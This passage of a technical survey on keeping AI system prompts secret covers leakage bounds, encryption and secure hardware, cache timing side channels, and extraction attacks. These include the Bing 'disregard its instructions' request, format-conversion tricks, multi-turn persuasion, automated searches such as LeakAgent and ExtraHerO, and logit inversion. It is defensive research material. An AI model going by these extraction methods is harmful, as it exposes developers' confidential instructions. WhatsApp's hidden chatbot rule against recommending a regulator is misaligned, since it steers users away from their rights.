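That is, we take the highest probability that any secret m gives each output y, add these up and take the logarithm. Each term is at most 1, so the total cannot exceed the number of outputs, and the simple bound still holds. If an assistant answers yes or no but is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, and the leakage is at most 0.85 bits instead of 1. Under noninterference the sum is 1 and the leakage is zero. For a deterministic system with several rounds, Mestel proves that it is enough to count the different output sequences the attacker could see under the best possible strategy.

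The same calculation works for a whole prompt. Assume the prompt has 1,000 tokens, and each token is about as hard to predict from the preceding ones as a choice among eight equally likely options, or 3 bits. The prompt then contains about 3,000 bits. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token of a reply can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a 500-token reply can carry up to about 8,300 bits.

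| What the attacker sees | Most it can reveal | Fewest needed for the code (13.3 bits) | Fewest needed for the prompt (3,000 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes/no answer | 1 bit | 14 | 3,000 |
| A choice among five departments | 2.3 bits | 6 | 1,293 |
| One token of free text | 16.6 bits | 1 | 181 |
| A 500-token reply | about 8,300 bits | 1 | 1 |

A single ordinary reply can therefore hold more than twice the prompt's information. Copying all 1,000 tokens would take two replies of this length, but a compressed or encoded version could fit in one. On the same assumption, an extracted prompt of 25,000 words, like the one for Claude Fable 5, would contain roughly 100,000 bits, enough to fill about twelve such replies. The bound is useful for restricted systems, such as a program that only approves or declines refunds, but it offers practically no protection for a chatbot that writes free text.

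These figures are maximums, and typical answers may reveal far less. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) calculates the minimum number of queries by dividing the information in the secret by the average leak per answer. At 0.05 bits per answer, extracting the discount code would take at least 266 queries. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) derives a similar minimum, log(1/ε)/I, where ε is the error rate the attacker will tolerate and I is the information each answer gives about what the attacker wants to know. Cutting the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent only doubles the minimum.

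A developer should be cautious about treating such a minimum as a safety margin, because nobody can measure I exactly. *Bits Leaked per Query* estimates a lower bound on I. If the true leak is larger than this estimate, the attacker needs fewer queries than the formula predicts.

Experiments show that ordinary answers can sometimes reveal nearly everything about a short secret. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to protect a number in their context window. All eight refused direct requests for it. The researchers then gave the models harmless, unrelated tasks and trained small decoder models to infer the number from the answers. They could generate as many training examples as they liked by writing their own confidentiality instructions and inserting numbers they chose.

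For four-digit numbers, the best attack recovered the complete number 82 per cent of the time from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44 per cent from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raising the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 10,000 to 82 per cent corresponds to leaking about 13.0 of the number's 13.3 bits. The leak seems to come from the effort to keep the secret, since models that systematically avoided the protected digits in their other output leaked more. On Opus, a decoder identified 64 per cent of digits under a long confidentiality policy but did no better than chance under a one-line instruction.

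An outsider may not always be able to carry out the attack, because the attacker must know how long the secret is and the instructions must single it out as something to protect. The headline figures also come from the most revealing tasks and the best decoders for each model. Two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, never leaked above chance when the secret number had four or more digits. A secret in the context window is therefore not always recoverable by this method, although the experiment does not rule out better methods.

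### The difference between a prompt's wording and its function

A working prompt must influence some answers, but that influence can be detected without the text ever appearing, so the theory does not make verbatim disclosure inevitable. Holtzman and West told models to avoid any theme or image associated with the secret word. Most models wrote stories so far removed from the word that the guessing model did worse than chance, which shows that the word still influenced the stories. But when the guessing model had to name the word, with up to 20 tries, it succeeded in only 2 of 210 cases, compared with 45 under the milder instruction.

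Many prompts can also produce the same behaviour. Customers might never notice whether the shop told its assistant to be friendly or to use a warm tone. If two prompts give every answer the same probability in every possible conversation, no amount of questioning can tell them apart. Exact equality is probably rare, since changing the wording is likely to shift a model's probabilities at least slightly, but the shift may be too small to detect in a realistic number of answers.

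*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures the success of prompt extraction in three ways. Fidelity is the similarity between the extracted text and the original. Functionality is the similarity between the answers the two texts produce. Adversarial utility is how much the extracted text improves the success rate of a further attack, such as prompt injection.

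One of their examples shows how badly similarity of wording can mislead. The original instruction tells an agent to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. One reconstruction tells the agent to refuse to do each of these things, yet it scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a standard measure of overlapping word sequences, because most of the words are the same. Another describes the right task in different words and a different format, and scores only 27, although it would be much more useful to a competitor who wanted to copy the service.

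The kitchenware shop's refund limit is part of the prompt's function. If the limit is a whole number of dollars up to $1,000, a customer who could submit claims of any size could find it with at most ten well-chosen claims, by seeing which ones the assistant approves. Even if the shop kept every word of the prompt secret, it could not hide the limit from such a customer without changing how refunds work.

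The discount code is different because nothing in principle forces it to leak to customers whose orders arrived on time. The assistant could treat them exactly the same whether the code was 4172 or 4173. A paraphrase of the prompt wouldn't help a bargain hunter, who needs the exact digits. But the assistant gives those digits to customers with late orders by design, and any of them can post the code on a forum.

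## Would encryption or secure hardware keep the prompt from users?

Encrypting the kitchenware shop's prompt would hide it from several people who might otherwise read it, but not from the shop's customers, because the model has to work from the prompt's contents and the application has to send customers readable answers. The shop could use any of four techniques, which differ in whom they exclude and where readable text reappears.

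| Technique | Who it shuts out | Where readable text reappears |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest (of stored files) | A thief with a stolen disk or backup | The application's memory, when it loads the prompt |
| Encryption in transit (of network traffic) | Someone tapping the connection | The model provider's servers |
| Trusted execution environment (hardware that isolates running code and data from the machine's operator) | The cloud company and its other clients | Inside the isolated hardware |
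| Homomorphic encryption (computing on encrypted data) | The company that runs the model | The answer, once the shop decrypts it |

The first two are routine and require few resources. Neither helps once an intruder controls the running application, because the application can obtain the key. Encryption in transit also protects the connection between the shop and its customers, but the customer is the intended recipient. If the assistant discloses the discount code, encryption only stops others from reading it on the way.

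### Trusted execution environments

In ordinary cloud computing, the staff who run a machine could in principle read its memory while the model is running. Intel's TDX prevents this by isolating a whole virtual machine on the main processor. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, have a confidential mode that extends this protection to the GPU.

Before the shop sends anything secret, it verifies what software the hardware is running, a step called attestation. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The shop checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. It releases the key that decrypts the prompt only if both checks pass.

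Secure hardware now reduces throughput only modestly. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8 per cent loss on NVIDIA's H100, which shrank as inputs grew longer and the GPU handled more requests at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200. The bottleneck is moving data in and out of the GPU, so it matters less when the GPU has more computing to do.

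*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the next generation, the B200, by comparing runs on one machine with the protection on and off. The protection reduced throughput by 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software but by 30 to 40 per cent with standard settings. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure, though their 1 to 3 per cent is not far from Chrapek and Copik's result. Cloud customers can already rent machines with this kind of protection. Google Cloud documents support for H100s with TDX, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

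A customer who wants the discount code from the prompt doesn't need access to the machine. Secure hardware isolates the computation but still releases the output, even if it includes the code.

Attestation may be more useful for integrity than for confidentiality. If the hashed software includes the system prompt, outsiders can check which prompt a live chatbot is using. They cannot check this from the public hashes of Grok's prompts.

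### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption would let a company run the model without ever seeing the prompt. If m is the prompt, x the customer's message and f the model's calculation, the scheme satisfies

Dec(sk, Eval(f, Enc(pk, m), Enc(pk, x))) = f(m, x)

The company receives both texts encrypted, runs Eval on them and gets an encrypted answer it cannot read. The shop decrypts the answer with its private key sk and passes it to the customer.

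The right-hand side of the equation is the answer the model would have given without encryption. If the ordinary model would answer x with the discount code, the encrypted one would too. The customer would then see the digits 4172, even though the company running the model never would.

The technique is also much less mature than secure hardware. Each multiplication requires operations on very large mathematical objects, and model steps other than addition and multiplication need approximations. Researchers have demonstrated it mainly on small models, and it is far too slow for a busy shop assistant.

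### Encryption does not prevent changes

Homomorphic encryption is malleable by design, meaning someone without the key can change the hidden content in a predictable way. If the refund limit is stored as an encrypted number, anyone who can compute on it can add 9,900 to it. Even a cipher with perfect secrecy can be malleable.

The standard example is the one-time pad. The shop picks a random key k as long as the prompt m, uses it only once, and computes

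c = m ⊕ k

Here ⊕ is exclusive or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Applying the same key again recovers m. Since every key is equally likely, any prompt of the same length could have produced c. Someone who sees c therefore learns nothing about m except its length: P(m | c) = P(m).

Now suppose an intruder makes the one-bit change that raises the refund limit from $100 to $900. The bytes for "1" and "9" are 0x31 and 0x39. If the key byte at that position happens to be 0x5A, the change works like this:

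| Step | Hexadecimal | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| The character "1" | 0x31 | 00110001 |
| Key byte | 0x5A | 01011010 |
| Encrypted byte | 0x6B | 01101011 |
| Encrypted byte after the intruder flips one bit | 0x63 | 01100011 |
| Decrypted byte, the character "9" | 0x39 | 00111001 |

The intruder doesn't need the key, because (c ⊕ d) ⊕ k = m ⊕ d for any key k and any change d. An intruder who knows the original wording of a passage can replace it with any other text of the same length. Counter mode, a common way of using the AES cipher, has the same weakness because it also XORs the text with a stream of key bits.

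Authenticated encryption lets the application detect such changes by adding a tag that depends on a secret key. In one standard construction, the shop encrypts the prompt with a first key, c = Enc(k₁, m), and then computes a short tag from c with a second key, t = MAC(k₂, c). The application recomputes the tag before decrypting and rejects the prompt if the two tags differ. If the intruder flips a bit in c, they need a new tag, which they cannot compute without k₂. A random guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds with probability 2^−128.

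The authentication tag doesn't replace a signature, because any program that can check a tag also has the key to make one. If only the release service should be able to approve prompts, the shop can sign the prompt and then apply authenticated encryption to the text and signature together.

Version 12 would then be secret and tamper-evident in storage. But once the application decrypts it for the model, the model's answers can reveal as much of it as they could without any cryptography.

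### Prompts in client software and web pages

A prompt can also leak without the model disclosing it, and ordinary security measures help prevent this. One common mistake is to put the prompt in software that runs on the user's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, gives some tasks to subagents that have their own prompts. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, obtained one of these prompts by questioning the tool and checked it against a copy that other researchers had recovered by decompiling the published software package. The two versions differed in wording but scored 0.94 on a measure of similarity in meaning.

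Encrypting the prompt inside the package would only slow down users who try to extract it, because they have the program, which needs the key to decrypt the prompt. The developer can instead keep the prompt on a server and add it to each request there, so the package never contains it.

A web page can expose instructions in the same way. In October 2026, Dan Saltman of the privacy company Redact found text in WhatsApp's help pages that browsers did not display. He counted 102 hidden blocks on 80 of the 545 pages (Saltman, 2026, *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*). Most were harmless, but one contained an instruction for an AI not to recommend contacting a data protection authority when a user could not delete an account. Another contained an instruction not to cite privacy laws once a user had mentioned legal action, even if the user brought those laws up.

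WhatsApp told WIRED, which reported the findings, that these were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug had put them in the pages. By 18 October the company had removed all the blocks, though the Internet Archive still had copies. Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026) reports that a spokesperson did not say how long the text had been exposed or whether other companies' chatbots had read it. It is also unclear whether the blocks were part of the bot's system prompt or reached it with retrieved help pages.

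The pages travelled over encrypted connections, but this did not keep the hidden blocks from visitors, because every visitor was an authorised recipient. A signature on the pages would have been valid and would not have concealed the blocks either. WhatsApp needed access control, meaning a server that sent the blocks only to the support chatbot.

### Timing leaks from shared caches

Prompts can also leak through a side channel, an unintended route such as response time. To read a prompt, a model computes intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token. Many requests begin with the same system prompt, so providers cache these results and reuse them when a new request starts with the same text, which lets the answer begin sooner. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) found that, on a 7-billion-parameter model, the wait for the first token was 22% as long for a cached request as for an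 uncached one.

If two customers of a provider share a cache, one can guess how the other's prompt begins, submit the guess, and time the response. A fast response suggests that somebody recently sent the same text. The attacker needs their own account with the provider, because a message typed into the shop's chat always comes after the shop's prompt and so cannot test the guess.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then used another account to send a prompt whose first 95 per cent was the same. They compared the response times with those for entirely new prompts, using a significance threshold of 10^−8. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all users. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for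 a model that turns text into numbers for search. Its chat model shared a cache only within each organisation. After they reported their findings, at least five providers made changes.

Confirming a guess is much easier than reading an unknown prompt. Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts token by token and failed because they could not reliably detect one extra cached token. They also could not simply repeat a measurement, because the first attempt puts the guess in the cache.

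Laboratory attacks have been more successful. *Governing the KV Cache* lists three with success rates of up to 100 per cent against unprotected versions of vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running models. But Gu and colleagues point out that one of the three ran without network delays, cleared the cache between measurements and averaged over 200 measurements per token.

Heavy traffic on a server also weakens the timing signal. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, timed pairs of cached and uncached requests on a vLLM server with real users. The cached request was faster in 79 per cent of pairs, but this fell to 63 per cent after two programs began sending extra traffic. Guessing would be right about half the time, so some signal remains, and Abu Bakar therefore does not regard heavy traffic as a defence.

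Short prompts are at less risk because they may be too short to be cached. OpenAI's current documentation gives a minimum of 1,024 tokens for its newer models, and Anthropic's *prompt caching* documentation gives 512 for its latest ones. The shop's four sentences are far too short to be cached by themselves. The average single-purpose prompt that Neumann and colleagues collected is between the two minimums, at roughly 700 tokens if each token is about four characters.

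Providers now mostly prevent this leak by separating customers' caches. OpenAI does not share caches between organisations, and Anthropic also separates the workspaces within an organisation on most platforms. OpenAI may also encrypt the cached values it stores, but encryption doesn't stop an attacker from timing responses.

Separation by account fails when many people use one account. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, normally uses its own accounts with them. In tests in late 2025, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found no cache sharing between customers who used OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks directly, but detected it at all three when customers went through OpenRouter. With Groq, timing wasn't necessary, because the usage data returned with each answer reported the cached tokens. With OpenAI, only 4.8 per cent of requests showed sharing. Fahey no longer detected sharing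 when users supplied their own provider keys.

The same problem can arise within one company. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, tested an attacker in the victim's own account who had to pick the victim's prompt from eight candidates. The attacker was right 28 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. For applications with many users, OpenAI suggests giving each user a separate cache key, which helps prevent this kind of probing.

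*Mirage* (2026) notes that users with separate caches lose the benefit of shared text. Sun and Xiao's system keeps one cache for everyone. To hide a match, it delays the first token until about when it would have arrived without one. With this delay, their timing tests could no longer detect hidden matches beyond measurement noise. The faster of the system's two versions kept about 98 per cent of the throughput of unprotected sharing.

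## How does the prompt get out through the model's output?

A customer who cannot read the kitchenware shop's servers or time its provider's cache can still read the assistant's answers. The table groups the known ways to extract a system prompt from a model's output by what the attacker sees.

| Route | What the attacker sees | Why it works | What it usually recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | The prompt in an ordinary answer | The model treats the prompt as text it can discuss | Exact wording or a description |
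| Changed format | The prompt translated, encoded or laid out as data | Training to refuse covers few such requests | Exact wording or fragments |
| Many turns | A small part of the prompt in each answer | No single message asks for the prompt | Meaning |
| Automated search | Answers to many machine-written requests | A program finds a request that the model does not refuse | Exact wording or meaning |
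| Inversion | Answers to harmless questions, or token probabilities | The prompt influences every answer | Meaning, and the exact wording of some short prompts |
| Agent actions | Text that an agent types, or the steps it takes | The agent reads the attacker's text while it works | Meaning and behaviour |

The last column matters because attackers want different things. An attacker who wants the discount code has to recover it verbatim, while one who wants the refund limit needs only the meaning. A competitor may need only functional copying, which is finding any prompt that makes another model behave like the shop's assistant.

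Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, combine wording and behaviour in one definition. If M is the model and P* the hidden prompt, the attacker looks for

P̂ = argmax_P sim(P, P*), subject to sim(M(P, x), M(P*, x)) > τ for every test message x

P̂ is the text most similar to the hidden prompt P* among the texts that produce similar enough answers. An attacker can check whether the answers are similar enough by comparing them, but cannot calculate sim(P, P*) without already having P*. It is therefore easier for attackers to confirm that they have copied an assistant's behaviour than to confirm that they have its exact words.

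### Why models disclose what they were told to protect

Zheng and colleagues trace successful extraction to two general weaknesses, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described in 2023 for attacks on safety training. One is that the model's aims can conflict. Developers train it to be helpful and to keep certain things secret, and an attacker can make disclosure look like the helpful choice. For example, a customer might pose as the shop's new developer and ask for help checking the refund rules.

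The other weakness is a gap in training. A model learns dozens of languages and file formats from an enormous amount of text, but it learns when to refuse from far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary language. It may therefore be able to write out its prompt in a format in which it never learned to refuse.

### Direct requests

The best-known early case is Microsoft's Bing Chat. In February 2023 Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, posted what appeared to be the chatbot's entire prompt. Liu had obtained it by telling the chatbot to disregard its instructions and then asking for the text that came before the conversation. The prompt contained the chatbot's code name, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose it. Microsoft confirmed that the rules were genuine. *LeakAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites the case as an example of how a leak can harm a developer's intellectual property.

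Training has made requests for the hidden prompt less reliable. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 such requests on two versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The most successful request recovered 36.5 per cent of the hidden prompts exactly from the base version, which had only learned to continue text. No request recovered any prompt exactly from the chat version, which had been trained to follow instructions and was also told to keep the prompt secret.

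Direct requests can still succeed. Zheng and colleagues told Claude Code that they wanted to compare its prompt with those of its subagents, and it immediately disclosed its own instructions, which ran to 6,973 tokens. The subagents refused at first, but Claude Code persuaded them to disclose theirs after the researchers told it to use an extraction strategy. A single question about their instructions also worked on most of the 41 commercial models the researchers tested, although nearly all described their instructions instead of quoting them.

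### Translated, encoded and reformatted prompts

A model that refuses to show its prompt may still convert it into another format. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, measured how much the requested format affects leakage. They wrote 80 system prompts for settings such as finance and healthcare, each containing sensitive details such as an access key, and kept the 46 that the models consistently protected against direct questions.

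They then sent seven models the same short request for the system prompt, changing only the name of the format. They had first checked that each model could produce each format. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether each answer contained a leak. The table gives the percentage of prompts that leaked in five of the 13 formats. YAML, TOML and JSON are formats for a program's data or settings, and Base64 rewrites data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols.

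| Model | YAML | TOML | JSON | Base64 | Morse code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96 | 91 | 24 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 85 | 87 | 59 | 4 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 | 63 | 37 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89 | 87 | 67 | 9 | 15 |
| Mistral Small | 66 | 76 | 69 | 21 | 7 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 77 | 80 | 53 | 17 | 20 |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 50 | 53 | 59 | 26 | 0 |

Sahu and colleagues argue that the models treated the request as a routine conversion of text they already had. Developers often ask models to turn notes into a settings file, whereas few people need text in Morse code. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because JSON is also very common, and GPT-4.1-mini leaked four times as many prompts in YAML as in JSON. Adding one word to the name of a format also consistently raised the success rate.

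The low rates for Base64 and Morse code don't necessarily mean that models guard their prompts better in those formats. A model may make mistakes when it encodes a long text, and the judge may then fail to recognise the result.

The percentages are also a poor measure of how often an attacker gets a complete prompt, because the judge counted a fragment or a paraphrase as a leak. The rates for the last three models are based on only 29, 30 and 34 prompts, not 46. The researchers chose widely used models that do not rely on lengthy reasoning, and several were small or old by 2026, so the newest models could behave quite differently.

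### Disclosure over many turns

An attacker can also collect the prompt in pieces. They might ask the shop's assistant which refunds it can approve, then how it treats late deliveries, and whether it ever offers compensation. A real customer could ask any of these questions. Together, the answers might reveal most of the prompt's meaning, though probably not the digits of the code.

Zheng and colleagues list 14 patterns for such conversations. Some move gradually from a harmless subject towards the prompt, and others distract the model with a different task. In the "foot-in-the-door" pattern, named after a sales technique, the attacker gets the model to agree to something small and then asks for a little more each time.

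Gradual questioning works partly because the model's earlier answers stay in the context window and influence later ones. If the assistant has already explained two of its rules, explaining the third is consistent with the conversation so far. Li and colleagues exploit this by including the parts of the prompt they have already recovered in their later questions.

In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, an attacking agent extracted the system prompt of GPT-5.2-codex, a coding model, in two turns after a direct question had failed. It first presented itself as a developer studying AI assistants and offered to help with a coding task. It then said that other models had shared their guidelines and asked for operational details. Another extraction took 11 turns, during which the agent tried different combinations of persuasion and distraction.

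### Automated search for a request that works

Developers can train a model to refuse known extraction requests, so researchers have built programs that search for new ones. In 2024, Bo Hui and colleagues introduced PLeak, which optimises a request using gradients. Gradients measure how a small change in the input would affect the model's output. Computing them requires access to the model's internals, so an attacker targeting a closed model has to optimise the request on an open one and hope that it also works on the target.

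PLeak's requests did not work well on newer models. When Nie and colleagues tested them on three open models, the answers scored only about 0.1 for similarity to the true prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The requests worked on only two of 12 popular applications in OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish chatbots with their own system prompts.

LeakAgent, Nie and colleagues' own method, needs only black-box access. It trains a small language model to write extraction requests by trial and error:

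1. The attacking model writes a request of 15 to 64 tokens.
2. The program sends the request to a target model whose system prompt the researchers know.
3. It scores the answer by how closely the words match the true prompt, with a small part of the score depending on the length.
4. It adjusts the attacking model so that high-scoring requests become more likely.

The program gives partial credit for imperfect copies of the system prompt. If it rewarded only perfect copies, nearly every early attempt would score zero and the attacking model would have nothing to learn from. The program also makes the first words of each request unusually random and gives a bonus to successful requests that differ from earlier ones.

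The researchers trained the attacker on 88 system prompts and tested it on 58 others. For each test prompt, they sent the five best requests ten times each and kept the best answer. On GPT-4o, the average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.471 for requests written by people. On Claude 3 Haiku, the method scored 0.530, about the same as an earlier search program, which scored 0.527. The training was unstable and sometimes failed completely.

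LeakAgent succeeded on all 12 GPT Store applications, and the handwritten requests succeeded on nine. But the true prompts of these applications are secret, so people familiar with such software judged only whether the extracted text was related to the application. Plausible text that the model made up could therefore have counted as a success.

*Just Ask*, the work by Zheng and colleagues, avoids training a model. Their agent chooses from a fixed list of 28 strategies, 14 of which use a single message and 14 a longer conversation. A ten-turn conversation could combine these in about four trillion ways. To decide what to try next, the agent gives each strategy s a score, called an upper confidence bound:

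UCB(s) = r̄_s + c · √(ln N / n_s)

Here r̄_s is the strategy's success rate so far, n_s is the number of times the agent has tried it, N is the total number of attempts, and c is a constant, which the researchers set to √2. The first term is higher for strategies that have worked more often. The second is a bonus for strategies the agent has rarely tried and so has little data on.

Suppose the agent has made ten attempts on the shop's assistant. Role-play has worked in two of four attempts, so its score is 0.5 + 1.07 = 1.57. Translation has failed in its only attempt, but its score is 0 + 2.15 = 2.15, so the agent tries it next. If translation fails again, its score drops to 1.55 while role-play's rises to 1.59, and the agent switches back to role-play.

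An attacker can't check an answer against the true prompt, so the agent treats an extraction as successful if repeated attempts and different strategies produce similar texts. This is a reasonable signal, though a model could also produce the same made-up text several times.

The formula probably explains only part of the method's success. The agent had 20 attempts per model, too few to try all 28 strategies even once, so it also had to reason about which ones suited the target. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, the full method reached a similarity of 0.867 within five attempts, while choosing strategies at random took ten. But with only three attempts, an agent that simply asked for the prompt scored higher than the full method (0.801 versus 0.756).

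### Inversion: reconstructing the prompt from ordinary answers

In an inversion attack, the attacker infers the hidden prompt from the model's outputs without having to ask for it. The attacker uses a second model, the inverter, which has learned from many examples which prompts tend to produce which outputs. Refusals do not stop this because the attacker either asks only questions the model will answer or uses information that even a refusal contains.

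Morris and colleagues first replaced one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym, and compared the model's next-token probabilities for the original and altered texts at points further and further along. The change soon had almost no effect on the most likely tokens, but the probabilities of unlikely tokens continued to differ. A complete list of probabilities therefore contains traces of much earlier text.

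Researchers trained an inverter, a model that reconstructs a prompt from the target model's output, with 222 million parameters. Its training data was about 2.3 million prompts, each paired with the target model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. The inverter recovered 27 per cent of test prompts exactly from the base version of Llama 2 and 23 per cent from the chat version. Handwritten requests for the prompt had recovered none from the chat version. The test prompts were short, at most 64 tokens. Even if the chat model's most likely next token begins a refusal, the probabilities of the other 31,999 tokens in its vocabulary depend on the prompt.

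Many providers do not show these probabilities, but an attacker can sometimes work them out. Some services let a customer add a bias to a token's score to make the model use it more often. If b is the smallest bias that makes token i the model's top choice, then

log p_i = log p_top − b

where p_top is the probability of the token that was originally most likely. If p_top is 0.5 and token i needs a bias of 3, its probability is 0.5 × e^−3, or about 2.5 per cent. The attacker can find b by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Doing this for every token in the vocabulary takes hundreds of thousands of queries.

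Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, reduced this cost with some simple algebra. Before choosing a token, a model summarises the context window in a vector h of D numbers. Each token i has a fixed vector w_i, and its probability is proportional to e^(w_i · h). For any two tokens i and j, the constant of proportionality cancels out:

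log p_i − log p_j = (w_i − w_j) · h

Each such difference is one linear equation in the D unknown numbers of h, so D suitable differences contain all the information in h. The attacker does not need to know the vectors w_i, because the inverter can learn to use h in this transformed form. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attacker therefore needs about 4,600 probabilities at each step instead of 100,277.

The saving makes it practical to read the probabilities at many steps of an answer instead of only the first. Later steps help because models often repeat or paraphrase parts of the prompt. With this method, the share of prompts recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat rose from 23 to 51 per cent, and from 17 to 60 per cent on a separate set of programming prompts.

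Most of these test prompts were short user requests, and the inverter did much worse on system prompts. On BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, it scored 79 on the short prompts but only 8 and 11 on two collections of system prompts. Nazir and colleagues think this is probably because developers train models not to reveal system messages. A provider can also block this attack by removing the bias setting, but some customers would lose a feature they use.

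*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) describes output2prompt, a method that works for an attacker who sees only the model's text output. The attacker asks an assistant four harmless questions about what it does and when people might use it, and collects 64 short answers. An inversion model processes each answer separately, so the memory needed grows in proportion to the number of answers rather than its square. It then generates one prompt that would explain them all.

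The reconstructions scored much higher on meaning than on wording. On artificial prompts written by GPT-3.5, they scored 37 on BLEU, and GPT-4o judged 99 per cent of them likely to produce similar outputs to the originals. On 29 real prompts from GPT Store applications, they scored only 6 on BLEU, but GPT-4o judged 66 per cent functionally similar. The artificial prompts were an easier test because GPT-3.5 had also written the training prompts. GPT-4o made its judgements by comparing the prompts, without running them.

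The researchers also report a cosine similarity of about 90 out of 100 for the real prompts. Cosine similarity compares the meaning of two texts as vectors of numbers. The score is less impressive than it looks, because in Morris and colleagues' tests, handwritten requests that recovered no prompt exactly still averaged 80. Nazir and colleagues left the measure out because it tends to be very high for all methods.

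Inversion misses instructions that do not affect the answers it uses. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that turns a historian into a technology expert when the user enters a secret keyword. Without the keyword, the inverter would recover only the historian role. At the shop, general questions might reveal the friendly tone and the subject of kitchenware, but probably not a discount code that the assistant gives only for late orders. Fairoze and colleagues did recover four-digit secrets from unrelated answers, but they trained their decoders specifically to extract a number.

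Newer work changes how the inverter is built. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) treats user prompts, for which the attacker may have only one answer, separately from system prompts, for which the attacker can collect as many answers as they like. According to the survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024, since updated), the method uses the language model itself to write the reconstructed prompt, and the attacker only has to train a small additional component that converts the observed answers into a suitable input.

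### Disclosure through an agent's actions

An agent that browses the web or operates a phone can leak part of its system prompt through the forms it fills in, the emails it writes and the search queries it sends, even if it never shows an attacker its full answers. The text then reaches whoever runs the website, receives the email or operates the search engine. An attacker who controls a page that the agent visits can put the extraction request on that page and also use the page to collect the reply.

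Li and colleagues studied this situation and first confirmed that complexity makes extraction harder. Simple extraction requests to GPT-4o succeeded less often as the system prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. They also succeeded less often when a program removed the model's reasoning and tool calls and passed on only the final answer.

The ExtraHerO attack builds a draft of the system prompt section by section, starting from a template of what such prompts usually contain, such as a role, a list of tools and an output format. After each answer from the target, one model updates the draft and lists what still seems to be missing, and another turns that list into the next question.

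A third component decides when to stop. If T_i is the set of different tokens in the i-th draft, it calculates the share of new ones:

IG_i = |T_i \ T_{i−1}| / |T_{i−1}|

If a draft with 200 different tokens gains 20 new ones, the share is 0.10. The attack stops when this share has stayed below 0.15 for several rounds and the notes on what is missing have also stopped changing. If the notes stay the same while many new tokens keep appearing, the program treats the target's output as made up and starts again with a different kind of question.

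When the researchers added working section by section to the basic cycle of question and revision, the share of important terms recovered fell from 17.1 to 13.6 per cent. It rose to 21.5 per cent only when they also added the rules for stopping and restarting.

On 150 chatbot prompts, ExtraHerO recovered the meaning better than five earlier attacks, scoring 75 out of 100 for similarity in meaning, compared with 63 for the best of them. It recovered the wording less well than plain requests for the prompt did, scoring 5 to their 11 on BLEU, which measures overlap in wording.

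The agent tests used six programs that operate phones, websites or desktop computers, all running on GPT-4o. The researchers put their questions in visible text on web pages and read what the agents typed in response. Similarity in meaning was between 78 and 87, but BLEU never exceeded 7.3. The share of important terms recovered ranged from 4 per cent for SeeAct, whose prompt contains very long tool descriptions, to 77 per cent for MobileAgent. The earlier attacks usually recovered none of these terms.

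On agents, Li and colleagues report average improvements of 12.2 per cent in fidelity, 34.3 per cent in functionality and 30.5 per cent in usefulness for further attacks. The functionality result is the most relevant to copying. When they gave the extracted prompts to other agents, the prompts from most earlier attacks produced similar-sounding text but the wrong actions. Only the prompts from ExtraHerO led those agents to choose many of the same actions as the originals.

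The evidence that a stolen prompt helps with further attacks is weaker than it looks. On chatbots, prompt injection succeeded 13 per cent of the time without an extracted prompt and 77 per cent with one from ExtraHerO, but the researchers also worded the injection differently in the two conditions. Even the prompts from output2prompt, which contained almost none of the important terms, raised the success rate to 41 per cent. At least part of the improvement may therefore come from the new wording rather than from what the attacker learned about the system prompt.

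## How often do deployed systems leak their prompts, and how good is the evidence?

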